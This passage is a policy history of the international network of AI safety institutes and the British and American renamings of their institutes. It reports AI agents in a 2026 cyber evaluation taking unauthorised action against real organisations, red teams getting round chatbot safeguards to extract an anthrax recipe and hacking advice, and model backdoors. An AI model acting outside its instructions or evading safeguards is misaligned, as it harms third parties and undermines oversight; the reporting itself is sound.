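- *Comprehensive*: they use several methods, connect what a model can do with the harm it could cause once people use it, and make estimates that evidence could prove wrong.
- *Multistakeholder*: they consult companies, academics and civil society, including people whom the system may affect.
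- *Iterative*: they repeat the work during development, before release and afterwards.
- *Reproducible*: they document it well enough for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop, to repeat it.

The opening sentence helps with the confusion over terms that Lang had noted. The members define "advanced AI systems" as including what the British call frontier AI, the Americans call dual-use foundation models, and EU law calls general-purpose AI models. Including all three terms instead of choosing one was probably the only quick solution, though a system may count as "advanced" for one member and fall outside another's rules.

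Assessment before release, which was missing from the Seoul Statement, appears here under "iterative". But the members do not say who should carry it out, and they claim no right to see an unreleased model. They recommend that assessors define a tolerance for risk but do not propose one. Adan and colleagues had advised the Network not to address how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values more than evidence.

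In this text the members say they are "committed" to building on the six qualities to establish a shared scientific basis. "Committed" is stronger than "plan", but two sentences later each member keeps the flexibility to "conduct, apply, and adapt" its own assessments. Two institutes could therefore produce assessments with all six qualities and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

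### Eleven million dollars for research on synthetic content

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI generates or alters. The members were concerned about sexual images of children, sexual images of adults made without their consent, fraud and impersonation. They outlined a research agenda with three main topics: how well existing methods of labelling AI-generated content withstand tampering, what new methods might work, and how to stop models from producing harmful material. Members planned to use the agenda as a reference when setting their own priorities. Canada hosts the published version, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*.

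The hosts announced "more than $11 million" for this research. Both the NIST fact sheet and the copy from the U.S. Department of Commerce give the same pledges:

| Funder | Pledge (US dollars) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | 3.8 million in one fiscal year | Safe AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | 1.42 million a year | Identifying and reducing the risks |
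| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years | Detecting, preventing and reducing the risks |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million | Scholarship in line with the agenda |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | 1 million | Safeguards in AI models and systems |
| Omidyar Network | 250,000 in 2025 | The agenda in general |

These pledges add up to $11.27 million, counting one year of the Korean and Australian money. Counting all four Korean years would raise the total to $16.67 million, so the hosts understated it in that respect. But they also included all of USAID's $3.8 million, which was for capacity building, research and deployment of AI in partner countries, with synthetic content only one part. Without the USAID money, $7.47 million remains. The American pledge fits under "inclusion" in the mission statement at least as well as it fits the research agenda. It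 was also fragile, as the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

Only three of the ten members pledged money. Every funder kept control of its own contribution. South Korea's, for instance, was to go through its own institute's research programme. None of the money paid for the Network's running costs.

Synthetic content was a sensible subject for a new group because fraud and fake sexual images were already a problem in many countries, and researchers can study watermarks without access to a company's unreleased model. The subject also differed from the national security concerns of the Bletchley testing session. The pledges attracted attention because they were the only result with a dollar figure, but they are weak evidence of which risks the members thought most serious.

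### An American chair, and the advice from two think tanks

The United States became the Network's first chair. The fact sheet gives the role to the country in one paragraph and to the US institute in another, and its authors left "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" for discussion at the convening. The mission statement, issued on the second day, covers none of these and does not mention a chair. The launch documents therefore set no term of office, no powers and no procedure for choosing a successor. (In December 2025 the UK took on a role called Network Coordinator.)

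The Network had no secretariat. According to Adan and colleagues, the British and American institutes shared the work of organising meetings and passing on information, with help from departments such as the US State Department. The UK institute also supported projects across the group.

Members had plenty of advice on these matters. CSIS's paper cites a letter of 21 October, so it was published at most a month before the meeting. Adan and colleagues wrote their paper for another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), at about the same time.

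| Question | CSIS | Adan and colleagues | At the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | A few attainable projects and a research agenda | Standards, information sharing and evaluations | Four broad areas; an agenda for synthetic content only |
| Leadership | More say for members that contribute more | Votes for core members only | US chair; no published voting rules |
| Secretariat | No proposal | A small one, with permanent and rotating posts | None |
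| Regular work | Meetings about every six months | Standing and temporary working groups | Three tracks at the meeting; no published schedule |
| New members | Open to countries that can contribute | Core, associate and observer tiers | One class of member; no criteria |
| China | No proposal | Associate status, or observer status for particular institutions | Outside |
| Common funds | No proposal | Voluntary at first | None |

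The members did best on priorities. CSIS had recommended that they begin with a clear statement of the Network's goals, functions, research agenda and working methods, if possible with a list of the risks they would test for. They produced the goals and part of a research agenda, but the think tanks may deserve little of the credit, since agreeing on priorities was already one of the meeting's tasks in the September announcement. CSIS also warned against spreading a small staff too thinly, and the four areas hardly narrowed the work because they cover nearly everything an institute does. The three tracks were narrower and closer to what CSIS had in mind.

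The members did less on companies' safety frameworks than Adan and colleagues wanted. By IAPS's count, only three of the sixteen companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework had done so before the San Francisco meeting. IAPS argued that the Network could develop a shared view of what a serious framework contains, which would make weak ones easier to spot. The idea was good and Paris offered a ready deadline, but the members did not make it a priority. The joint statement on risk assessment cites the companies' promises only as background.

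The two papers differed most on who should run the Network. CSIS would have given more influence to members that invest more money, staff and expertise. It expected this to favour the US and the UK, and it urged the US to earn the lead rather than insist on it. Adan and colleagues proposed permanent secretariat posts, probably for the same two countries, with one to three rotating posts for others. Both plans would reward the members doing most of the work, but would leave the Network exposed if the US or the UK lost interest. Adan and colleagues also mentioned a later option, a secretariat inside an international organisation such as the OECD. This would have been slower to arrange but less dependent on elections.

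Adan and colleagues took Bletchley, where Chinese officials had attended only some sessions, as a precedent for involving China. They suggested associate membership, which would let China join working groups without voting or seeing everything. If even that was too much, the Network could admit individual institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which had built a widely used evaluation platform, or a policy institute at Tsinghua University. Haven (2024), in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, also favoured tiers of membership, but partly because she thought Trump unlikely to support an organisation that welcomed Chinese members. Clear criteria might keep the Americans in while allowing some contact with Beijing. The founding documents contain no tiers. The closest the hosts came to granting observer status was inviting scientists from non-member governments to the two-day meeting.

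Members did what IAPS recommended on unreleased models, perhaps because it required no change. Adan and colleagues opposed giving the whole Network access to these models, partly because the Network, unlike the US and UK governments, could not put pressure on a company that refused. The most sensitive testing stayed with a few governments. According to TIME, the US and UK institutes released preliminary findings that week from their joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found that people could "routinely" get around its safeguards. The US also set up a national taskforce under its institute, with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency among its members, to test models for military, nuclear, biological and cyber risks. The hosts listed the taskforce among the results of the launch, although it had no foreign members and one of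 its purposes was to maintain American leadership in AI.

### How participants saw the incoming administration

Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting. In his campaign platform he had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which he said "hinders AI Innovation". He had not said what he would do with the US institute, and his transition team did not reply to questions from O'Brien and Ortutay that week. The institute was vulnerable because no act of Congress had established it. According to CSIS, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked Congress in October to establish it in law before the end of the year.

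Raimondo argued in her speech that the work belonged to neither party. "This room is bigger than politics," she said, adding that dangerous AI was in nobody's interest. She said that the US institute was not a regulator and was "not in the business of stifling innovation", and repeated Kelly's argument that safety helps innovation. But she also spoke of the possibility of human extinction and asked why anyone would choose to allow it.

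In September she had instead told the Associated Press that the US probably needed "to move beyond a voluntary system" and that Congress should act. By the launch, the US had elected a president who had campaigned against AI rules, so it made sense to present the institute as a help to business. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not face the same political constraint. On a panel that day, he supported mandatory testing of advanced models but warned that governments would have to be "really careful" about how they did it.

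Outside the meeting, experts disagreed about how much would change under Trump. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on the institute's work. Some evidence supported this view. Trump had signed two executive orders on AI in his first term, one promoting research and one on trustworthy AI in government, and those policies had carried over into the Biden administration. Much of the institute's work was also technical and had industry support.

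Haven was less confident, pointing to Trump's record of abandoning international agreements such as the Paris climate accord. She advised the Network to focus on catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and less on bias and fairness, which Trump and his adviser Elon Musk had both denounced. She also wanted it to present itself as a place to share testing methods, with no hint of regulation, as the mission statement already did. The funding fit her other advice less well, since she said Musk had consistently cared more about catastrophic risks than about deepfakes.

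West was discussing the American institute, while Haven was mainly discussing American membership of the Network. An administration might keep a testing body for national security but lose interest in meeting foreign counterparts. CSIS offered an argument for staying in the Network that did not depend on enthusiasm for AI safety. The EU's AI Office had to prepare codes of practice by May 2025 for the developers of the most powerful models, almost all of them American, and the Network gave Washington direct contact with the officials in charge.

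The other members could do little about the American election except continue their work. The UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a second conference in San Francisco that week on AI companies' safety frameworks.

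## The United Kingdom renames its institute, February 2025

The third AI summit, the AI Action Summit, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Network's members had discussed a roadmap towards it in San Francisco, but the leaders' statement from Paris does not mention the Network or any AI safety institute. The British and American governments, which had done most to organise the Network, refused to sign the statement. Three days after the summit ended, the UK removed the word "safety" from its institute's name.

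### Two refusals in Paris

According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, took note of the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on transparency and "information integrity". They also covered energy use, jobs and access to AI in developing countries, but not cyberattacks, weapons or the testing of advanced models. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, together with the EU and the African Union Commission. All eight of the Network's other members signed.

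The British government gave two reasons for refusing to sign. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The government added that it agreed with much of the rest and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute still found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government objected to.

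As the UK complained, the statement does not mention national security. The UK's complaint about clarity is less convincing, because it had co-hosted the Seoul summit nine months earlier and signed a text there that was at least as vague.

The US "declined to set out its reasons", according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that he also said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. CSIS concluded that the two governments had refused "for very different reasons". On this evidence, the British wanted more in the text about security risks, and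 the Americans wanted less international governance of any kind.

Downing Street insisted that the decision, which came in the same week as the renaming, was not about the US. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, nevertheless welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility on safe and ethical AI. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by contrast, concludes that the refusal and the continued funding of the institute could show a willingness "to defend the Bletchley legacy".

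### The announcement of 14 February

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

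The government named several partners:

- the Home Office, which would work with a new criminal misuse team in the institute, at first on ways to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI
- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, which would help to assess the risks of frontier AI
- the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity

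The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which the Sovereign AI unit, a government body separate from the institute, had negotiated to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. The agreement had little to do with testing, but Amodei said Anthropic would also continue to work with the institute on evaluations. The government was therefore seeking Anthropic as a partner for economic growth while its institute tested the company's models, and it announced both together. Critics who already thought the institutes were too close to developers could reasonably have cited this.

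The press release gives too narrow an idea of the institute's work because it does not mention loss of control, one of the four areas in the institute's founding paper of 2023. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". Kyle (2025) repeated the point ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons technology committee, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

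Kyle also said the tests were "not a barrier to market access", which matched the founding paper's assurance that the institute was not a regulator. Before the renaming, a written statement on the UK Parliament website had set out the government's plan to place "binding requirements" on the few companies developing the most powerful systems and to strengthen the institute's role. Neither the Munich speech nor the press release mentions that plan.

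### How much of the work changed

Kyle said both that the institute's work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus". In a statement to Parliament on 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle wrote that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that it had focused on security "from the start".

The founding paper does not fully support them, since it listed bias and damage to democracy among the first subjects for testing. But these subjects had become less prominent by the spring of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which Hogarth wrote nine months before the renaming, describes tests on publicly available models in four areas, none of which was bias. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser already sat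 on the institute's advisory board.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Published tests, April 2024 | Announcements, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Tested | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Tested | Included |
| Strength of safeguards | Included | Tested | Results in Kyle's speech |
| Loss of control | Included | Tests on "autonomous systems" | In the speech and letter, but not the press release |
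| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime given as an example | Not a separate area | Included, with a new team |
| Damage to democracy | Included | Not a separate area | "Democratic values" mentioned, but no research planned |
| Bias | Included | Not a separate area | Excluded |

Hogarth was therefore mostly right about what the institute did, but not about what the government had originally asked it to do. The renaming removed bias from the mandate, but the institute had already stopped giving bias much attention in its published tests. The main addition to the mandate was crime, especially child sexual abuse.

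The government also changed what it meant by "security". In the founding paper, the word covered only the protection of AI systems themselves. In 2025 ministers used it to mean protecting the country from what people might do with AI, and sometimes from the AI itself. Much of what the government had called "safety" in 2023 it now called "security".

If the work was much the same, the government needed another reason for the new name, and Kyle said it matched "what most people would expect" of such an institute. The government probably also wanted to please the new American administration, though nobody in it admitted this. In Paris, Vance had said that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Three days later, Kyle assured an audience of foreign officials that his scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and did not decide what counted as bias. Haven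 had given the Network similar advice before Trump took office. The timing suggests American pressure, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the institute had already been moving towards security.

### Staff and money

The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff on its website. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, gives a total of roughly 100 employees, including people from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The counts differ slightly, but either would mean that the institute had about tripled in size.

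Its budget is harder to track. CSIS put it at about £50 million a year in 2024. The New York Times reported £360 million of government backing, without giving a period. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about $10 million a year, or about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or £60 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used. Annual spending had thus probably grown by roughly a fifth since 2024, much less than the number of staff.

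In October 2026, the government promised the institute a larger increase of £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers were responding to a series of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the money is weak evidence about the effects of the name change 20 months earlier. The same package included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). With its own laboratory, the initiative may take over some of the institute's work on biological risks.

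### What the institute has published since

The institute's later research is a better test of the critics' fears than ministers' speeches are. Its work on safeguards plainly continued. Kyle reported in Munich that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards, and the leading models still were in May 2026. A New York Times reporter watched the institute's red team send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The team had also recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours. It passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems.

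The institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models on cybersecurity. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison fits Kyle's instruction to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The finding also matters for safeguards, because a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

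Loss of human oversight became a more prominent concern, partly because of an accident. In July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that staff had run one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Staff had designed the test to measure how a criminal could misuse a model, but a strict division between "security" and "safety" would have made little sense here, because the test also produced evidence about models acting outside their instructions.

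In November the institute's directors warned the prime minister about human control of AI in a letter that the institute published, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, quotes them as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but described themselves as "highly uncertain".

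The institute has published less on social effects but has not abandoned them. Its study of how conversational AI persuades people appeared in *Science*. Persuasion is relevant to elections as well as fraud, so the study partly addresses the "damage to democracy" in the founding paper. However, the institute's website lists national security, public safety, safeguards, alignment and control among its research subjects, but not bias or discrimination.

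### A narrower remit or a new label?

TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the change as a "definite shift towards cybersecurity". In this reading, "safety" had also covered chatbot misinformation and AI's effects on society, which the institute would now neglect. The description was too narrow even in February 2025, because the government had named weapons and child abuse alongside cyberattacks. The later work on persuasion and human control makes the description look even weaker.

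The criticism is stronger on bias. Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance. Dividing the work this way is reasonable in principle, since a team that is good at testing for bioweapons may not be good at testing for discrimination in hiring. But companies had promised the institute early access to their models, and Kyle did not claim that the other programmes had anything similar. The government might therefore test an unreleased model thoroughly for its knowledge of pathogens but not test it for discrimination. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has since merged Kyle's department into a new business ministry, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

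The institute's research followed much the same course before and after February 2025, which strongly supports the view that only the name changed. The case is weaker for the mandate, because a director who wanted to test models for bias could have cited the founding paper in 2024 but would now have to reconcile that work with a minister's statement to Parliament.

### From a research directorate to the centre of government

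Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, also announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to direct strategy on growth and public services. In September 2026, Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute gained easier access to the prime minister, but at some risk of being drawn closer to politics.

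The institute's standing abroad had also risen. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive access for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement. But it still had no power to demand a model. In October, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute remained "fit for purpose".

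Burnham responded on 30 November by giving the institute a larger international role. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced that it would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, with human control over AI systems as its core principle. Companies were still only being asked to cooperate. The prime minister called it a compact on "AI *safety*", returning the word "safety" to the centre of British policy, though the institute kept its newer name.

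### What changed for the Network's other members

None of this required the Network's consent, because the founding texts had left "AI safety" undefined. Much of the members' existing plan survived. The research agenda on synthetic content, for example, covered fraud and sexual images of children, the crimes that the new British team would study. But a member that wanted to work on discrimination could no longer expect much help from the Network's largest institute.

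Secrecy was a more practical concern. Kyle said in Munich that the UK could not discuss the results of its wider model testing publicly but would "share them with our allies". He did not say whether he meant the Network's members, NATO or a few intelligence partners. In his statement to Parliament, he promised allies "scientific research" and did not mention unpublished results. Working more closely with defence and intelligence bodies may give the institute better information about threats, but it probably also gives it more information that it can't share with the Network's nine other members.

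An agreement with Australia gives some idea of what a partner can get. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* reports that in May 2026 the two countries' institutes agreed to share information on frontier capabilities, research findings and good practice in evaluation, and to allow staff exchanges. The Australian body still had "Safety" in its name, but this evidently did not prevent the agreement. The announcement does not promise Australia access to unreleased models or to the full results of British tests.

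The UK had already become Network Coordinator in December 2025, according to Werner (2025) in *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*. Burnham's offer to open up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries may go further than the Australian agreement, but he did not say which countries would qualify or what they would be allowed to see.

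## The United States renames and redirects its institute, June 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI. The US institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it and could keep it running without the order. But the order had given NIST much of its work on AI and required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. That reporting requirement, the closest thing to regulation in the American system, lapsed more than four months before the institute was renamed.

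On 23 January, Trump signed a replacement order, Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI action plan within 180 days. His intentions for the institute remained unclear until June.

### An institute without a director or a seat in Paris

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in early February. Days later, Reuters reported that the American delegation to the Paris summit would include none of the institute's technical staff. Less than three months earlier, the institute had hosted the Network's members in San Francisco, partly to prepare for that summit.

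Vance, who led the delegation, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. This objection mattered more for the Network, because opposing such rules later became part of the institute's job.

On 19 February, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, including some at the institute. The institute was about a year old and had hired most of its staff recently, so it was highly vulnerable to the cuts. The figure of 500 covered all of NIST and does not show how many of the institute's staff eventually left.

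### The tasks in Lutnick's statement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The centre stayed within NIST and kept much of its previous work:

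| Task in June 2025 | Before June 2025 | Old or new |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help with voluntary standards | Standards and voluntary guidance on safety, security and testing | Old, but narrower |
| Industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research | Worked with developers without this title | New status |
| Voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified tests for national security risks | Voluntary tests before release, starting with the same risks | Old |
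| Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | A national taskforce from November 2024 | Old |
| Assessing American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI and international competition | Not among its published tasks | New |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not among its published tasks | New |
| Representing US interests abroad | Convened and chaired the Network | New purpose |

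Lutnick wanted the security tests to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute had already started with these subjects under Kelly, but the word "demonstrable" was new. It probably served to exclude more speculative dangers such as loss of control. A risk can become demonstrable, however, so after agents under test attacked real organisations in July 2026, the centre could have studied such behaviour without departing from Lutnick's wording.

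The work on foreign systems changed the centre's character more. Some of it is ordinary security research, such as looking for backdoors, and is useful to any government whose citizens use the models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. For example, a coding model might insert a security flaw whenever it recognises a certain customer. But the work also includes measuring other countries' adoption of Chinese AI and the "state of international AI competition", which is closer to market intelligence.

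Lutnick did not mention two of the tasks the institute was given in 2023: developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content and providing test environments for researchers. Seven months earlier, the American hosts had helped to launch the Network's only published research agenda, which was about labelling AI-generated content.

Lutnick also gave the centre a diplomatic role, which was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". He did not mention the Network or cooperation with allies. The Biden administration had partly shared his aim. Its officials had hoped the Network would prevent a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation, but they had proposed to do this by harmonising approaches with other members. Lutnick treated foreign regulators as opponents.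 One of those regulators, the EU's AI Office, was a member of the Network, so American scientists discussing test methods there now had European counterparts who enforced a law that the Americans' own centre had been told to resist.

### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House published the action plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, contains several more jobs for the centre:

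- testing Chinese frontier models for censorship and "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and publishing the results where appropriate
- helping to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- working with the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (understanding why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack
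- writing guidelines for federal agencies that want to evaluate AI systems themselves
- holding meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare evaluation methods

The plan was more supportive of safety research than Lutnick's statement. It acknowledged that experts often can't explain a model's output and that this makes AI risky to use where lives are at stake. It justified studying this problem on military grounds, but the research would be much the same if it were called safety research. The plan also suggested that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This would give test results some legal weight, which neither the old institute nor the new centre could do alone.

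Researchers at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) welcomed the research on interpretability and control, as well as the plan's emphasis on standard-setting by the centre and other agencies.

The plan was less consistent on bias. Under it, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which many companies use. The government was to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and the centre was to look for political bias in Chinese models. The administration did not object in principle to the government testing models' political output, but it rejected tests for discrimination and kept those that suited its dispute with Beijing.

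The White House's summary page, *AI Action Plan*, lists headings in the international part of the plan on exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in governance bodies. Another heading calls for the US government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. The plan thus places the testing of dangerous capabilities under foreign policy, next to export controls, and the wider science of evaluation under innovation.

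### How the British and American changes differed

The British and American governments renamed their institutes within four months of each other, and both dropped the word "safety". The institutes are most alike in their testing. Both kept testing models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, still depended on developers' consent, and promised that testing would not get in the way of business.

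| | United Kingdom, February 2025 | United States, June and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New words in the name | "Security" | "Standards" and "Innovation" |
| Main addition | Crime, especially fraud and child sexual abuse | Foreign systems, competition with China and opposition to foreign rules |
| Bias | Excluded | Discrimination absent; political bias in Chinese models added |
| Loss of control | In the minister's speech and letter | Not in Lutnick's statement; research on control in the action plan |
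| Foreign models | Tests of models "wherever they come from" | Separate tasks for "adversary" systems |
| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | To be guarded against if "burdensome and unnecessary" |
| Other governments | Results to be shared with allies | US interests to be represented |

The biggest difference is in foreign policy. Kyle did not complain about other countries' regulation, and the British government had itself been planning "binding requirements" for the companies that develop the most powerful models, nearly all of them American. If ministers had gone ahead, CAISI's instructions could have covered the British law as well as the European one. The two institutes still had their memorandum of understanding on research and testing, which does not depend on agreement about regulation.

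The UK mostly adjusted its mandate to fit what its institute was already doing. The US kept the testing and added new purposes to it. Ten governments can share a method for finding security flaws, but several of the new purposes, such as dominating international standards, only make sense for one country.

### The reasons for the change, and the objections

Lutnick justified the change by claiming that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" for far too long. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but did not name any standard that had limited them. Few restrictions were left to lift by the day of the announcement, because the institute's guidance had always been voluntary and Trump had already revoked the reporting duty in Biden's order.

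Lutnick said the centre would free innovators from standards that invoked national security while ensuring that their systems remained "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Paulo Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". The two aims could be compatible if Lutnick objected only to standards that used national security as a pretext, but he did not explain how to distinguish these from real security tests.

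The administration's better argument was that the government needed to understand Chinese AI. DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could come close to the American leaders, and businesses everywhere could download its models. The government needed to find out whether those models were safe to use. Whatever one thinks of the new name, it was sensible to give the institute this task because it already had the skills.

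Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial systems but would still evaluate their safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a sharp departure from Biden's approach.

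In July 2025, a month after the announcement, Carvao argued that the government was moving from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing programme better. Carvao's objection about accountability looked speculative at the time, because the centre was to keep testing models and publishing guidance. It became more convincing a year later, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

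Kelly had argued that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation. Lutnick kept innovation as the goal but left out safety and trust. If Kelly was right, a centre that tests well but can't tell the public what it found will do less for adoption than the administration hopes.

### NIST's consortium drops "safety" as well

More than 280 organisations had joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the institute's group of outside partners. When NIST first called for members in 2023, its director, Laurie Locascio, said the consortium would bring together agencies, companies and "impacted communities" to help make AI "safe and trustworthy", according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023). VentureBeat reported that the consortium's work would include guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and watermarks.

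NIST announced on 29 May 2026 that it had renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and was looking for new members. The action plan had used this name ten months earlier. The consortium would now focus on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", and one of its aims was to promote the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treated the change as part of the shift under Trump.

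The six task groups look more familiar than the aims. They are to work on:

- "zero drafts", meaning early versions of testing standards that NIST passes on to private standards bodies
- tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI
- gaps and open questions in evaluation methods
- misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models used for intelligence analysis
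- templates for documenting data sets, models, systems and tests
- chemical and biological security, a group that NIST is restarting from the old consortium

The action plan had told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework, but the topic remains here because intelligence analysts need reliable answers. NIST expects "much of the Consortium's previous work" to continue, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. Evidence from the task groups supports this, although NIST did not expect activity to resume "in earnest" until August 2026.

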